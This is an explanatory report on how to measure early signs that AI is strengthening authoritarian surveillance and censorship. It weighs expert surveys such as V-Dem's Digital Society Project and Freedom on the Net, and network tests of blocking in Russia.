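# Measurable early warning signs that AI is strengthening authoritarian social control

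## How AI changes social control, and what an early warning must detect

Authoritarian social control is the set of methods a government uses to keep its own population from threatening its hold on power. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, reduce a dictator's aims to three: knowing what people do and plan, influencing what they believe, and influencing how they behave. Digital technology serves all three. The political scientist Steven Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, singled out artificial intelligence (AI) among the newer tools because it connects the others and makes each of them more useful. Signs that can be measured early are of interest because, if AI greatly reduces the resources that control requires, a government could close off opposition before outsiders notice.

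Digital repression is the use of digital technology by a state or its agents to monitor, censor, mislead or punish people for political reasons. Feldstein gives a similar definition in a 2021 interview with the United States Institute of Peace, *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression*, and lists internet shutdowns as a separate technique. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism* (Earl, Maher and Pan, 2022) uses a broader definition of repression, which includes any action that makes activism harder or riskier. The review covers companies and powerful individuals as well as states.

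Social control includes four activities. Surveillance gathers information about people. Censorship removes information or makes it hard to reach, while propaganda supplies the government's own version of events. Punishment penalizes a particular person, with anything from a fine to a prison sentence. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) treats surveillance as support for the other three, since officials use it to decide what to delete, whom to arrest and which message to push. The categories overlap. For example, a televised confession punishes one dissident and serves as propaganda for everybody else. They are still worth separating because they leave different traces. A deleted post leaves a gap in a public record and an arrest may leave a court file, but surveillance can leave nothing that citizens would see.

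### The labour limit on repression

All four activities have traditionally needed large numbers of people. In 1981, when Poland's security service was trying to break the independent trade union Solidarity, it had an estimated 84,000 informers, according to Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati in *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace*. Other people then have to read what informers send, judge which parts matter, open a file and pass it to an officer with the power to act.

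Steinberg and colleagues list what a state needs to carry out repression: the ability to identify a threat, the expertise to deal with it, agents who follow orders, and physical infrastructure such as prisons and telecommunications networks. The need for obedient agents limits a ruler politically as well as financially. A ruler who depends on thousands of agents has to pay them and keep them loyal, and their loyalty can depend on their relatives, their opinions and who they think may soon be in power.

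The internet loosened only part of this limit. Information became easy to collect once people wrote their views down in public, but reading it remained laborious. As Steinberg and colleagues point out, having more data can even make a threat harder to find, because there is more irrelevant material to search through. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to classify, summarise and write it, can do some of this reading.

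A hypothetical police office in a provincial city collects 10,000 public posts a day from local accounts, and its chief wants the names of people who call for a demonstration against the governor. On an ordinary day, 20 of the posts do this, each from a different person. An officer can read two posts a minute for six hours a day, so reading every post would take 14 officers, and writing reports on the people they identified would take additional time.

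The office cannot spare 14 officers, so it searches by keyword. A clerk enters "march", "square" and the governor's name, and the search returns 600 posts, most of them about football, traffic or the weather in March. One officer reads them in five hours and finds eight real calls to protest. The search misses the other twelve because their authors used a nickname, a joke or a minority language. An officer then spends 45 minutes on each of the eight, working out who owns the account and writing a file.

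Now the office installs a language model. It takes over labour at four points:

1. Watching. A script passes every post to the model, in any language the model handles, and nobody has to maintain a word list.
2. Reading. The chief describes the target in a sentence ("posts that urge people to gather against the governor, even indirectly"), and the model compares each post with that description.
3. Judging. The model gives each post a score, and the office chooses the score above which an officer takes a look. Suppose this catches 19 of the 20 calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts, or about 100.
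4. Reporting. For each confirmed author the model drafts a file from earlier posts, with a probable name, an employer and a list of frequent contacts. An officer checks the draft in five minutes.

| | Everything by hand | Keyword search | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts an officer must read | 10,000 | 600 | 119 |
| Calls to protest found, of 20 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Hours spent reading | 83 | 5 | 1 |
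| Hours spent on files | 15 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Officers needed | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The comparison between the last two columns matters most for measurement. The office goes from two officers to one, which no outsider would notice, while the number of people it can identify more than doubles. Identifying that many people by hand would have required hiring about fifteen more officers, which someone might have noticed.

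Although the example is invented, its parts are real. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that state surveillance systems already use abilities such as classifying text, mapping social networks, extracting names and writing code, and that general chatbots now offer these abilities to anyone. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also described state-linked groups using its model for surveillance.

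AI-assisted social control still needs people to enforce it. A model can draft the file, but an officer still has to visit the person. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) identifies this as the central weakness of AI-assisted rule, because enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) observes that China still relies on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations, despite its cameras and filters. A smaller staff also creates a risk, because one defector among five technicians does more damage than one among thousands of informers.

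Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that errors set a further limit on these systems. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99 percent accurate, it will flag roughly 10,000 innocent people as well as the ten. Officials can check every alert, which requires the labour they had hoped to save, or act on the alerts unchecked and make enemies of innocent people. In the police office, 100 of the 119 flagged posts are false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which seems too strong. A better model that wrongly flagged one post in 10,000 instead of one in 100 would give the office about one false alarm a day. Their other reasons should remain valid for longer. People change how they write once they know what attracts attention, and local officials distort the numbers to please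 their superiors.

A government may also not mind the errors. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), investigators found that an elaborate system of cameras and databases in the Chinese region of Xinjiang fed detention decisions that followed simple fixed rules. The state has detained Uyghurs en masse there despite this crude logic.

### Capacity, use and effect

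An indicator can measure any of three stages: capacity, when the state has bought or built the tools; use, when officials apply them to people; and effect, when people change their behavior as a result. In the invented city, the contract for the model is an example of capacity, and the scored posts, files and visits are examples of use. If residents stop writing about the governor or stay away from the square, that is an effect.

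A leading indicator changes before the harm it warns of, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. The same statistic can be either, depending on the harm. Arrest counts come too late to warn the people arrested, but they may still give early warning that a city's residents will stop speaking out.

Earlier signals tend to be weaker, because capacity can go unused or serve another purpose. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a system that lets passengers pay by face recognition, as a convenience for riders. By 2022 the authorities had used it to identify 141 residents whom they detained over protests, Sania and colleagues report. A warning at its launch would have been right about Moscow, but applying the same rule elsewhere would mean issuing a warning about every transport company that installs face-recognition payment gates.

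Heavy use of AI also does not guarantee stronger social control. The China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, counted a continuing rise in incidents while digital control deepened. Carrozza and colleagues take this as evidence that technological power is not the same as political control, but they concede that surveillance may have prevented other protests. Protests that police prevent do not appear in any dataset, so an absence of recorded protests can reflect either contentment or very successful repression. Steinberg and colleagues raise this question and leave it open.

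The stages can also occur out of order, because announcing a system can have a real effect even when the system is hardly used. People who believe that an all-seeing algorithm is monitoring them may censor themselves before it works, or when it does not exist. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking.

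### Five tests for an indicator

Surveys, network tests, purchase records and company reports all measure different things, so comparing them takes a common set of questions.

1. How early does it move? The delay before publication counts too. A contract signed in January warns nobody if it first appears in a dataset the following spring.
2. Is it AI-specific? An AI-specific indicator would change if a government adopted AI and stay still if repression grew by other means.
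3. Which countries does it cover? The most closed states often leave the thinnest records. Sania and colleagues chose systems with public documentation in English, and even so found less about oversight and safeguards in the Chinese and Russian cases than in most of the others.
4. How easily can a government hide from it? Officials can classify a contract. They can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on their own machines and out of its maker's sight.
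5. Does a baseline from before AI exist? For chatbots built on language models, "before" means before late 2022. For face recognition it ends sooner, since a Malaysian security force announced a partnership to equip its officers with it in early 2018.

AI-specificity is the hardest of these to satisfy, because repression can grow without AI. A new leader, a harsher law or a larger police budget will each produce more arrests. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red, which required a database and somebody willing to misuse it but no machine prediction.

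AI is also rarely used alone. Carrozza and colleagues describe it as one layer in a stack that includes biometric databases, internet filters and device tracking, many of which predate recent machine learning. When these tools together help police find a protester, it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* argues that AI can extend authoritarian practices and make them cheaper but does not originate them. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) expresses concern about the technology but takes no position on whether AI is a central cause of the wider authoritarian trend.

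Feldstein told USIP that curbs on political and civil liberties are causally related to the deployment of digital repression. Governments that already repress are therefore more likely to buy AI, so AI purchases would correlate with political arrests even if the software had no effect.

A comparison over time could better show whether the model is the cause. Suppose one city installs the model in March and a similar one in September, under the same laws and with the same number of police. If the number of new files jumps in each city in the month it installs the model, the model is a plausible cause. But this comparison requires adoption dates, which governments seldom publish. The police or the company that runs the model hold the most useful data, such as posts processed per officer or the hours between a post and a file.

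### Telling repression from lawful policing

The software in the invented office could also find a man who threatens to bomb a school. A record of the purchase would look the same for either use, and democracies buy such tools too. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States and face-recognition vans in Britain, and found features that enable authoritarian practices under every type of government.

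Scholars disagree about whether to limit the subject to autocracies. Talgatova limits her review to them because, she argues, motives and institutional constraints differ in democracies even where the tools overlap. *Digital Authoritarianism*, by Koh and Schumann, defines the phenomenon by its practices, so it can appear under any government. The second approach is more useful for an early warning, because a definition restricted to autocracies would miss a democracy that is becoming one. That approach needs a criterion that applies to every type of regime, and three questions provide one.

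The first concerns whether the police target people because they suspect a crime, or because of an opinion, a group membership or attendance at a demonstration. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, objects to surveillance that covers people merely because they took part in a protest.

The next thing to check is the system's purpose. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, quotes a definition of transnational repression (a state's pursuit of its critics abroad) that depends on the intent "to deter, silence or punish dissent", and the same wording applies to repression at home. Intent is hard to observe, so what officials ask the system to produce is often better evidence of its purpose.

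The last question is whether an independent body can check and stop the surveillance. *Digital Rights Internet Freedom Topic 6 Surveillance and Privacy* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the UN human rights office requires public surveillance to have a basis in law, be necessary for a legitimate aim and be proportional. A check must also work in practice. Police who search the American licence-plate network have to log a reason, but many entries are too vague for an audit to reveal much.

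By this criterion, surveillance counts as repression when it targets people for their peaceful political activity and serves to deter or punish that activity. A missing legal check does not by itself prove repression, but it removes the best way to rule it out. Even a court's approval does not rule out repression, because a law can make dissent a crime.

Some cases are easy to classify, such as that of Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police identified using the metro's cameras after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Other cases will stay in dispute. According to *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026), US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to monitor social media continuously and has sought contractors to send it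 daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". The agency's stated purpose, spotting threats to its operations, is lawful. But a summary of negative references selects people by opinion, so the plan fails the test of target. Whether it also fails the test of purpose depends on what the agency does with the names.

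## Expert surveys of digital repression

It usually takes judgement to say whether a government watches people because of their opinions and whether any court could stop it, so comparing some 180 countries on these points requires people who know each one well. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based in Gothenburg, collects ratings from more than 4,000 experts and turns them into yearly country scores. Since 2019 its surveys have included the Digital Society Project (DSP), a set of questions on the internet and politics. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording of the questions. The DSP scores go back to 2000, and Facebook helped pay for the first round of data collection.

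### From five opinions to one score

V-Dem tries to recruit at least five experts for each set of questions about a country, and it averaged 5.1 in the latest round, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem relaxes this rule for a few countries where independent experts are hard to find or would be in danger, and it keeps all experts' names secret. Each expert works alone, picks one of several fixed answers for each year and states how confident they are in it.

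A plain average of the answers would mislead, because experts apply the same words differently. Two people with identical information about a country may disagree on whether its surveillance is "mostly" or "somewhat" comprehensive. Some are also more careful than others. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, therefore use an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of the exam questions at the same time. Its core is one formula:

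P(rating at most k) = Φ(τ_rk − β_r·z)

- k is an answer category, such as 0 or 1.
- r is the expert, or rater.
- z is the country's true position that year, on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly.
- τ_rk (tau) is the point at which expert r switches from category k to the next one up. The paper's equations use the letter γ for it.
- β_r (beta) is the expert's reliability. It equals one divided by the size of the expert's typical error, so a careful expert has a high β.
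- Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is 84 percent and Φ(−1) is 16 percent.

Two equally reliable experts will often rate the same country differently if one is stricter than the other. For example, on the DSP question about social media monitoring, where 0 is the worst answer, an invented country is at z = −1 and both experts have a reliability of β = 1. The lenient expert chooses 0 only for countries they judge to be below −1.5, so the probability that they give this country a 0 is Φ(−1.5 + 1), or 31 percent. The strict expert has a threshold of −0.5, which raises the probability to 69 percent.

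If surveillance increases and z falls to −2, the lenient expert's probability of choosing 0 rises from 31 to 69 percent. For a careless expert with the same τ but a β of 0.1, the probability rises only from 8 to 10 percent. The careless expert's answers contain almost no information about the country, and the measurement model gives them little weight.

Nobody knows z, τ or β in advance, so the measurement model estimates them together. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a guess about each unknown and revises it using the ratings. Its starting guess for z is the experts' average rating, weighted by their stated confidence. To compare experts from different countries, V-Dem has some of them rate a second country. It also offers all of them vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that anyone can rate without special knowledge.

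The result is a range of plausible values for z. V-Dem publishes the median as the country's score, along with an interval that contains 68 percent of the probability. Most scores lie between −5 and 5, with 0 near the average of all countries and years. The interval's width depends heavily on the number of experts. By the paper's formula, the standard deviation is at least about 0.41 with five experts who each have a β of 1, and at least about 0.58 with two. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using scores based on three or fewer experts.

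Because a score of −1.3 means little to most readers, V-Dem also converts the estimates back to the original answer scale. In the codebook's example, a country with a 90 percent probability of belonging in category 4 and a 10 percent probability of belonging in category 3 gets a converted score of 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.9. The converted scores are easier to read, but they stretch differences in the middle of the scale and shrink them at the ends.

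V-Dem treats a change between two years as real when their 68 percent intervals do not overlap, which is a fairly loose standard. If the errors in the two years were independent and equally large, about one comparison in six would meet it without any true change, or some 30 false alarms among 180 countries. The actual number should be lower, because mostly the same people rate both years and their errors partly cancel out. Anyone using the scores as an early warning would still want a stricter rule.

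### What the digital questions can register

Five of the DSP questions come closest to the work that AI can take over. None of the survey's questions mentions AI.

| What experts rate | Stage | Ends of the scale | Likely effect of adopting a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of social media | Use | 0 (virtually everything) to 4 (almost nothing) | Falls as coverage grows, then stops at 0 |
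| Censorship of social media | Use | 0 (all platforms blocked) to 4 (no political censorship) | Falls, but may rise where deletion replaces blocking |
| Capacity to regulate content | Capacity | 0 (almost none) to 4 (all content) | Rises if experts count software as a resource |
| Reliance on private actors | Capacity and use | 0 (the state does everything) to 4 (companies do everything) | Could move either way |
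| Arrests for political content | Use | 0 (extremely likely) to 3 (extremely unlikely) | Moves only if arrests become far more common |

The monitoring question is the most useful of the five. Experts judge how comprehensive "the surveillance of political content in social media" is, and the middle answer describes a state that watches key political issues about half the time. If a government at that level starts using a language model to read everything, its score should drop by one or two categories, provided the experts find out. But the score should also drop if the government hires 5,000 extra readers, because the question measures how much the state watches, not how it does so.

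The censorship scale gives its worst score, 0, to a government that "simply blocks all social media platforms", and a 1 to a government that successfully censors all political content on them. A government might block every platform because it cannot control what people post, then lift the block once it acquires software that finds and deletes individual posts. Its score would improve from 0 to 1, although its censorship would be more precise and harder for users to notice. The ranking is defensible, since people who want to talk to their relatives may be better off, but as a warning sign about AI, the score moves in the wrong direction.

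Experts rate capacity by judging whether the government has "sufficient staff and resources" to regulate online content under existing law. With the language model, the hypothetical police office had half the staff but could identify more than twice as many people. An expert who looks mainly at staff would see no growth in capacity, or even a decline.

The question on private actors separates governments that police the internet themselves from those that leave it to companies such as internet providers. Neither end of the scale is better or worse. AI could push a country toward the state end, if a ministry starts running its own model, or toward the private end, if the law obliges platforms to install automatic filters. A sudden move in either direction would be a good reason to look more closely at a country, but readers cannot tell from the score alone what happened.

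Arrests are easier for experts to observe than surveillance, but the survey measures them coarsely. Experts choose from only four answers to estimate how likely a citizen who posts against the government is to be arrested. If two million people post criticism in a year and the police arrest 400 of them, the chance is 0.02 percent. If AI helps the police triple the arrests to 1,200 the next year, the chance is 0.06 percent. "Extremely unlikely" fits both years, so the experts' answer may not change despite 800 more arrests.

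### The ceiling effect

A scale has a ceiling effect when it cannot record further worsening in a country that already has the worst score. On the monitoring question, the worst score corresponds to the answer "The government surveils virtually all content on social media."

Once all the experts have chosen 0, the lowest answer, their scores can't show that repression has worsened. For example, all five experts might choose 0 for a state that in 2021 stored every post, searched the archive by keyword and had officers read the results. If in 2025 the state started using a language model to read every post as it appeared, including jokes and posts in minority languages, and to draft a file on each critic, the difference for people in that country would be enormous, but the experts could only choose 0 again.

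The continuous scale behind the ratings does not solve the problem. If z fell from −4 to −5, the probability that the lenient expert in the earlier example would choose 0 would rise from 99.4 to 99.98 percent, a difference too small to detect with five ratings. Pemstein and colleagues also merge any run of years in which no expert changes a rating into a single observation, because experts often judge whole periods at once and treating each year as a fresh judgement would make the scores look more certain than they are. As a result, the invented state's score for 2025 would be identical to its score for 2021.

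Converting scores to the original scale further compresses differences at the bottom. A country with a 95 percent probability of belonging in category 0 and a 5 percent probability of belonging in category 1 has a converted score of 0.05. That score can fall by at most 0.05, whatever the government does.

The scale's limit matters most for countries likely to have the most advanced systems. Scores for countries with moderate surveillance can still fall, and a warning could do the most good there because opposition parties, courts and journalists may still be able to act on it.

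### Delay and revised scores

V-Dem releases its data every March. The March 2026 release covers 2025, so the changes it records are about two to fourteen months old when it comes out. Each yearly score is an average over the days of the year, so a change on 1 November affects only 61 of 365 days and moves that year's score by about a sixth of its full size.

The larger delay comes from the experts' own sources. If a ministry starts using a language model on 1 November 2025 and a leak exposes this in June 2026, the March 2027 release is the first that can reflect the leak, 16 months after the ministry began. Surveillance is particularly prone to this delay because people can see at once that a website is blocked but may never learn that someone has read their posts.

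V-Dem also recalculates its entire dataset every year and corrects earlier values (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). Even if nobody has changed their mind about a country, its scores can shift slightly because some experts have been replaced or because of random variation in the computer simulation. New experts also rate earlier years, knowing what happened later.

This makes it easy to overestimate how early the survey would have provided a warning. In the example, experts who join in 2027 might correctly date the change to 2025. A researcher who downloads the data in 2028 would then see a drop in 2025 and might conclude that the survey had detected it immediately. A fair test must use the version of the data that was available at the time. For the DSP, such tests can begin only with the first release in 2019, because experts rated most of the years from 2000 to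 2018 in retrospect. The tests can still use a few years of ratings made before chatbots, but none made before face recognition.

### The Digital Repression Index

The *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) combines the DSP answers into two broader measures using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a common dimension behind several related variables. The repression measure combines eight variables: website filtering, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns, social media censorship, monitoring, arrests, and false information spread by the government and by political parties. The capacity measure combines four others, which cover the ability to filter websites, shut down the internet, defend against cyber attacks and regulate content.

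Measuring capacity separately from use helps with early warning. If a country's capacity score rises while its repression score stays low, it has acquired means of repression that it is not yet using, which is when legal limits would help most. The DSP has both capacity and practice questions for filtering and shutdowns, but it has only a practice question for monitoring. Neither the survey nor the index built on it measures a government's ability to analyse what people write, the ability that language models improve most.

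Combining variables also weakens any signal specific to AI, because factor analysis keeps what the variables have in common and discounts a change in only one of them. If a government adopted AI for monitoring and changed nothing else, seven of the eight variables would not change. The index is also slow to appear. Feldstein published the 2024 values in January 2026. It is better suited to comparing countries over a decade than to detecting a change in a single country.

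### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, publishes a separate assessment called Freedom on the Net. It scores countries out of 100 using 21 questions, and each edition covers June of one year to May of the next. Unlike V-Dem, which provides only numbers, Freedom House publishes a report explaining each country's score, so readers can check which events it reflects.

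One prompt in the questionnaire for Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023) comes close to being AI-specific. Analysts consider whether the state procures, or makes service providers procure, "advanced technology to automate censorship or increase its scope". But this is one of several prompts under a broader question about blocking, and the answer is combined into the score for that question. Publishing it separately would give researchers a yearly yes or no on automated censorship in each country with almost no extra work.

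The latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), reports a sixteenth consecutive year of global decline, with conditions worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in 8. Iran's score fell the most, and it joined China and Myanmar as the worst environments, while Estonia was the freest. Iran's fall had little to do with AI. The authorities cut off nearly all internet access for 20 days during the protests of January 2026, and after the war began in February, most of the population was offline for about 88 days. An index should react strongly to shutdowns, but this means its scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI.

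A country's score can also stay the same while surveillance continues. The United States kept its score of 73, although Vesteinsson describes extensive federal surveillance of online activists who mobilised over the presence of immigration agents in Minnesota. The restrictions that lowered the score by three points in the previous edition persisted but did not lower it again.

Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) assessed 72 countries and found that internet freedom had declined in 27 and improved in 17. For 2026, the organisation paused its assessments of 34 of them. *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the freeze in US foreign aid removed funding for the survey. The share of countries in decline rose from 38 to 42 percent between the two editions, but this may only reflect which countries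 remained in the survey. A government can now go unassessed in the year it adopts a new system.

Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's index of electoral democracy has a correlation of 0.90 with Freedom House's ratings of political rights, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.85 with Polity, another long-running democracy index. These figures support V-Dem's method in general, but they concern elections, and a country can hold poor elections without being able to analyse social media. The obvious check on the DSP is to compare it with Freedom on the Net, question by question. Even close agreement would be limited evidence, because both groups of experts may rely on the same news stories. Automatic network tests offer a more independent check, but only for blocking.

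### The 2026 Democracy Report and the dispute over bias

In V-Dem's main report for 2026, Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's population living in autocracies. They classify 44 countries as becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005. Freedom of expression was deteriorating in 44 countries, up from 7 in 2005. Among the governments moving toward autocracy, 32 censored the media and 30 repressed civil society.

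Democracy is back to its 1995 level when averaged across countries, but back to its 1978 level when countries are weighted by population, because several of the most populous ones have declined. The country average peaked in 2012 and the population-weighted average in 2003, so chatbots cannot have started the decline, although they could be speeding it up now.

V-Dem reports that the US score for liberal democracy fell by 24 percent in one year and that the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. Its election indicators did not change, because experts rate them only in years with a national election. Expert scores can therefore fall fast when events are public and dramatic, while parts of the same index stay fixed until the next national election.

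Some political scientists doubt that the global decline is as large as these numbers suggest. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need no expert judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. To explain the gap between these indicators and expert ratings, they consider whether experts have become more pessimistic and rate the same conditions more harshly, or whether leaders have turned to subtler methods that election results do not capture. They do not rule out a major decline that only subjective judgement can detect, but they argue that the evidence does not establish one.

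The measurement model cannot distinguish a real decline in a country from a shift in standards shared by all the experts. It corrects for experts who are always strict or always lenient, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If every expert became stricter in the same year, τ in the formula would rise for all of them, and the probability of a low rating would increase exactly as if z had fallen. The published score would show a decline even if the country had not changed.

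Several replies address the question with data. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, examined 19 waves of surveys on American democracy and found no sign of the suggested bias, though they acknowledge they could not test the claim directly. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, responds for Freedom House to the suggestion that alarmed media coverage has influenced coders, many of whom live in the United States. That suggestion also fits V-Dem poorly, because its rule is that most experts on a country should come from it or live there.

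*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether global pessimism affects how experts describe their own country. The experiment surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024, and 88 percent believed that democracy had declined worldwide. A randomly chosen half answered a question about global democracy before one about their own country, and the other half answered in the opposite order. If global pessimism has an effect, the experts asked about the world first should describe their own country more negatively.

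They rated the trend in their own country only slightly lower than the other group did, at 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement). The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.02, so it could be due to chance. They also rated the trend in local restaurant quality lower, at 0.63 against 0.71, a larger and statistically significant difference.

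Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate conditions in their own country from those in the world when they judge democracy, the subject they know best. The result counts against a large bias, but the interval still allows for an effect of a tenth of the scale. Nearly nine in ten experts were already pessimistic, so a reminder of the global situation could add little to what they believed. Little and Meng are concerned with the effect of the belief itself, which the experiment did not test. Several members of the research team also help to run V-Dem.

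The dispute is harder to resolve for digital repression than for elections. Researchers can count votes and seats, but there is no public total of the posts that police have read. AI gives governments subtle methods of repression that leave few objective traces, so the case for expert judgement is stronger here than elsewhere. The risk of bias is also greater, because an expert who reads every week about AI surveillance in other countries may start to assume it is happening at home and lower the monitoring score without local evidence.

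### Questions that would single out AI

The DSP could become more AI-specific with a few additional questions. Four would cover most of what is missing:

1. "Regardless of whether it does so, could the government use software to read and classify most public posts in the country's main languages?" This would supply the missing capacity question for monitoring. The answers could run from no ability, through keyword searches, to software that recognises indirect criticism.
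2. "How do officials usually find the posts for which they punish people?" Experts would choose between tip-offs, officers who read posts themselves, keyword searches and software that judges meaning. The answer would change if AI replaced human readers and stay the same if a government merely hired more of them.
3. "How soon after a critical post do officials usually contact its author?" With answers from months to hours, this would reduce the ceiling effect, since a state that already watches everything can still become faster. More police could also speed up the response, so it should accompany the second question.
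4. "In which year did the authorities begin to use such software, and what is your evidence?" Adoption dates would let researchers check whether arrests rose after each country's own starting year. The evidence would separate experts who have seen a contract or a court file from those who are guessing.

V-Dem's vignettes could test whether experts are biased about AI. Half of the experts would rate an imaginary country where 300 officials read social media and the police arrest 50 people a year for what they post. The other half would rate a country where ten officials using a language model cover the same amount of social media and the police make the same number of arrests. If the second group gave lower scores on monitoring, that would suggest that mentioning AI is enough to shift the ratings. Repeating identical vignettes every year would also show whether experts were becoming stricter.

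The new questions would take years to become useful, because any values for earlier years would again be retrospective. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) argues that such rankings help to define the problem they claim to measure. This is a reason to start soon, since a practice that no survey covers is easy to overlook. Many experts also could not honestly answer the second and fourth questions, because few people outside a security service know how it finds a post. The survey should therefore offer "I don't know" as an option and publish how many experts in each country chose it.

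## Network tests of blocking, and what they show in Russia

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) provides a free app that volunteers around the world use to test whether they can reach a list of websites and messaging services over their own connections. The app can record within seconds that a website will not open, and OONI publishes the results, often on the same day, whereas V-Dem publishes its experts' ratings once a year. The tests also supply a date and a technical trace, which expert surveys lack, but they cover only blocking. Russia is a good test of whether they could also reveal a censor's use of AI, because its government has now built a traffic filter based on machine learning.

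### One web test, step by step

Suppose a volunteer in Kazan tests a news site. OONI's *Web Connectivity* explains that the app first records which resolver the phone uses (the server that translates site names into numerical addresses). The app then tries to open the page step by step, while a control server on another network does the same. If the results differ, something between the phone and the site may be interfering.

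1. Name lookup. The phone asks the resolver for the site's address. If the answer is the address of a warning page, the operator is tampering with the lookup. An unfamiliar address proves less, because large sites direct visitors in different places to different servers.
2. Connection. The phone tries to connect to that address. If the control server succeeds and the phone fails, a filter may be blocking the address, or the site may be refusing visitors from Russia.
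3. Encryption handshake. The phone and the site agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The phone normally begins by sending the site's name unencrypted, in a field called the server name indication (SNI), which a filter on the route can read. If the connection works and then breaks as soon as the name goes out, filtering by name is the likeliest cause.
4. Page comparison. The phone requests the page, and the app compares features such as its title and length with the control's copy. A notice that the authorities have restricted the site settles the question. A page of a different length may just be a local version.

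OONI labels a result "confirmed blocked" only if its app detects a known block page or an address associated with censorship. It labels other suspicious results "anomalies". A filter that silently drops traffic returns neither a block page nor such an address, so more advanced censorship can be recorded as only an anomaly, which is weaker evidence.

A single failed test is weak evidence that a site is blocked. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) points out that the reset packets censors use to break connections can also result from ordinary network errors. For example, if volunteers test 2,000 sites once each in a country where the government blocks 20 of them, and 2 percent of tests of the other sites fail by accident, the results will contain 20 true alarms and about 40 false ones. If researchers count a site as blocked only when it fails on three different networks,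 and the accidental failures are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.02.

However, some faults are not independent. A site that turns away all Russian visitors will fail on every Russian network. *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022*, by Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, describes how foreign organisations restricted Russian users after the February 2022 invasion, while Russia restricted foreign sites. Researchers cannot distinguish these two kinds of restriction by repeating the test, so they have to find out where on the route the connection breaks.

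### Volunteers, remote probes and outage monitors

Volunteers see what ordinary users see, but their numbers are uneven, and they take a risk because their network operator can record that they tried to open banned sites. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (*Throttling Twitter*, 2021) knew of nobody in Russia whom the government had arrested or fined for such measurements. A year later, Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (*TSPU*, 2022) decided against asking volunteers to trigger censorship because the situation had become too volatile.

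Censored Planet, a project at the University of Michigan, tests for blocking from outside a country, so it doesn't need volunteers inside. One of its techniques uses echo servers, machines that return whatever they receive. A computer abroad sends an echo server in the country a message containing a banned site's name, and the server sends it back. If the connection then breaks, but doesn't break when the message contains a harmless name, a filter on the route has reacted to the banned name.

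Tests run from outside a country can miss blocking entirely when the filter's response depends on where a connection begins. Russia's central filtering boxes generally act only on connections that begin inside the country. Xue and colleagues report that in 2022 Censored Planet, which tests from outside Russia, could not detect the blocking of play.google.com, while more than 70 percent of OONI's tests from within Russia showed an anomaly.

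A filter may also react to testing in ways that distort the results. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023) describes a filter that starts ignoring machines that probe it too often, which makes blocked sites look open. It also keeps blocking a connection for a while after the offending request, so the next site tested on that connection can look blocked when it is not. The researchers spread their tests over several commercial servers and changed addresses frequently.

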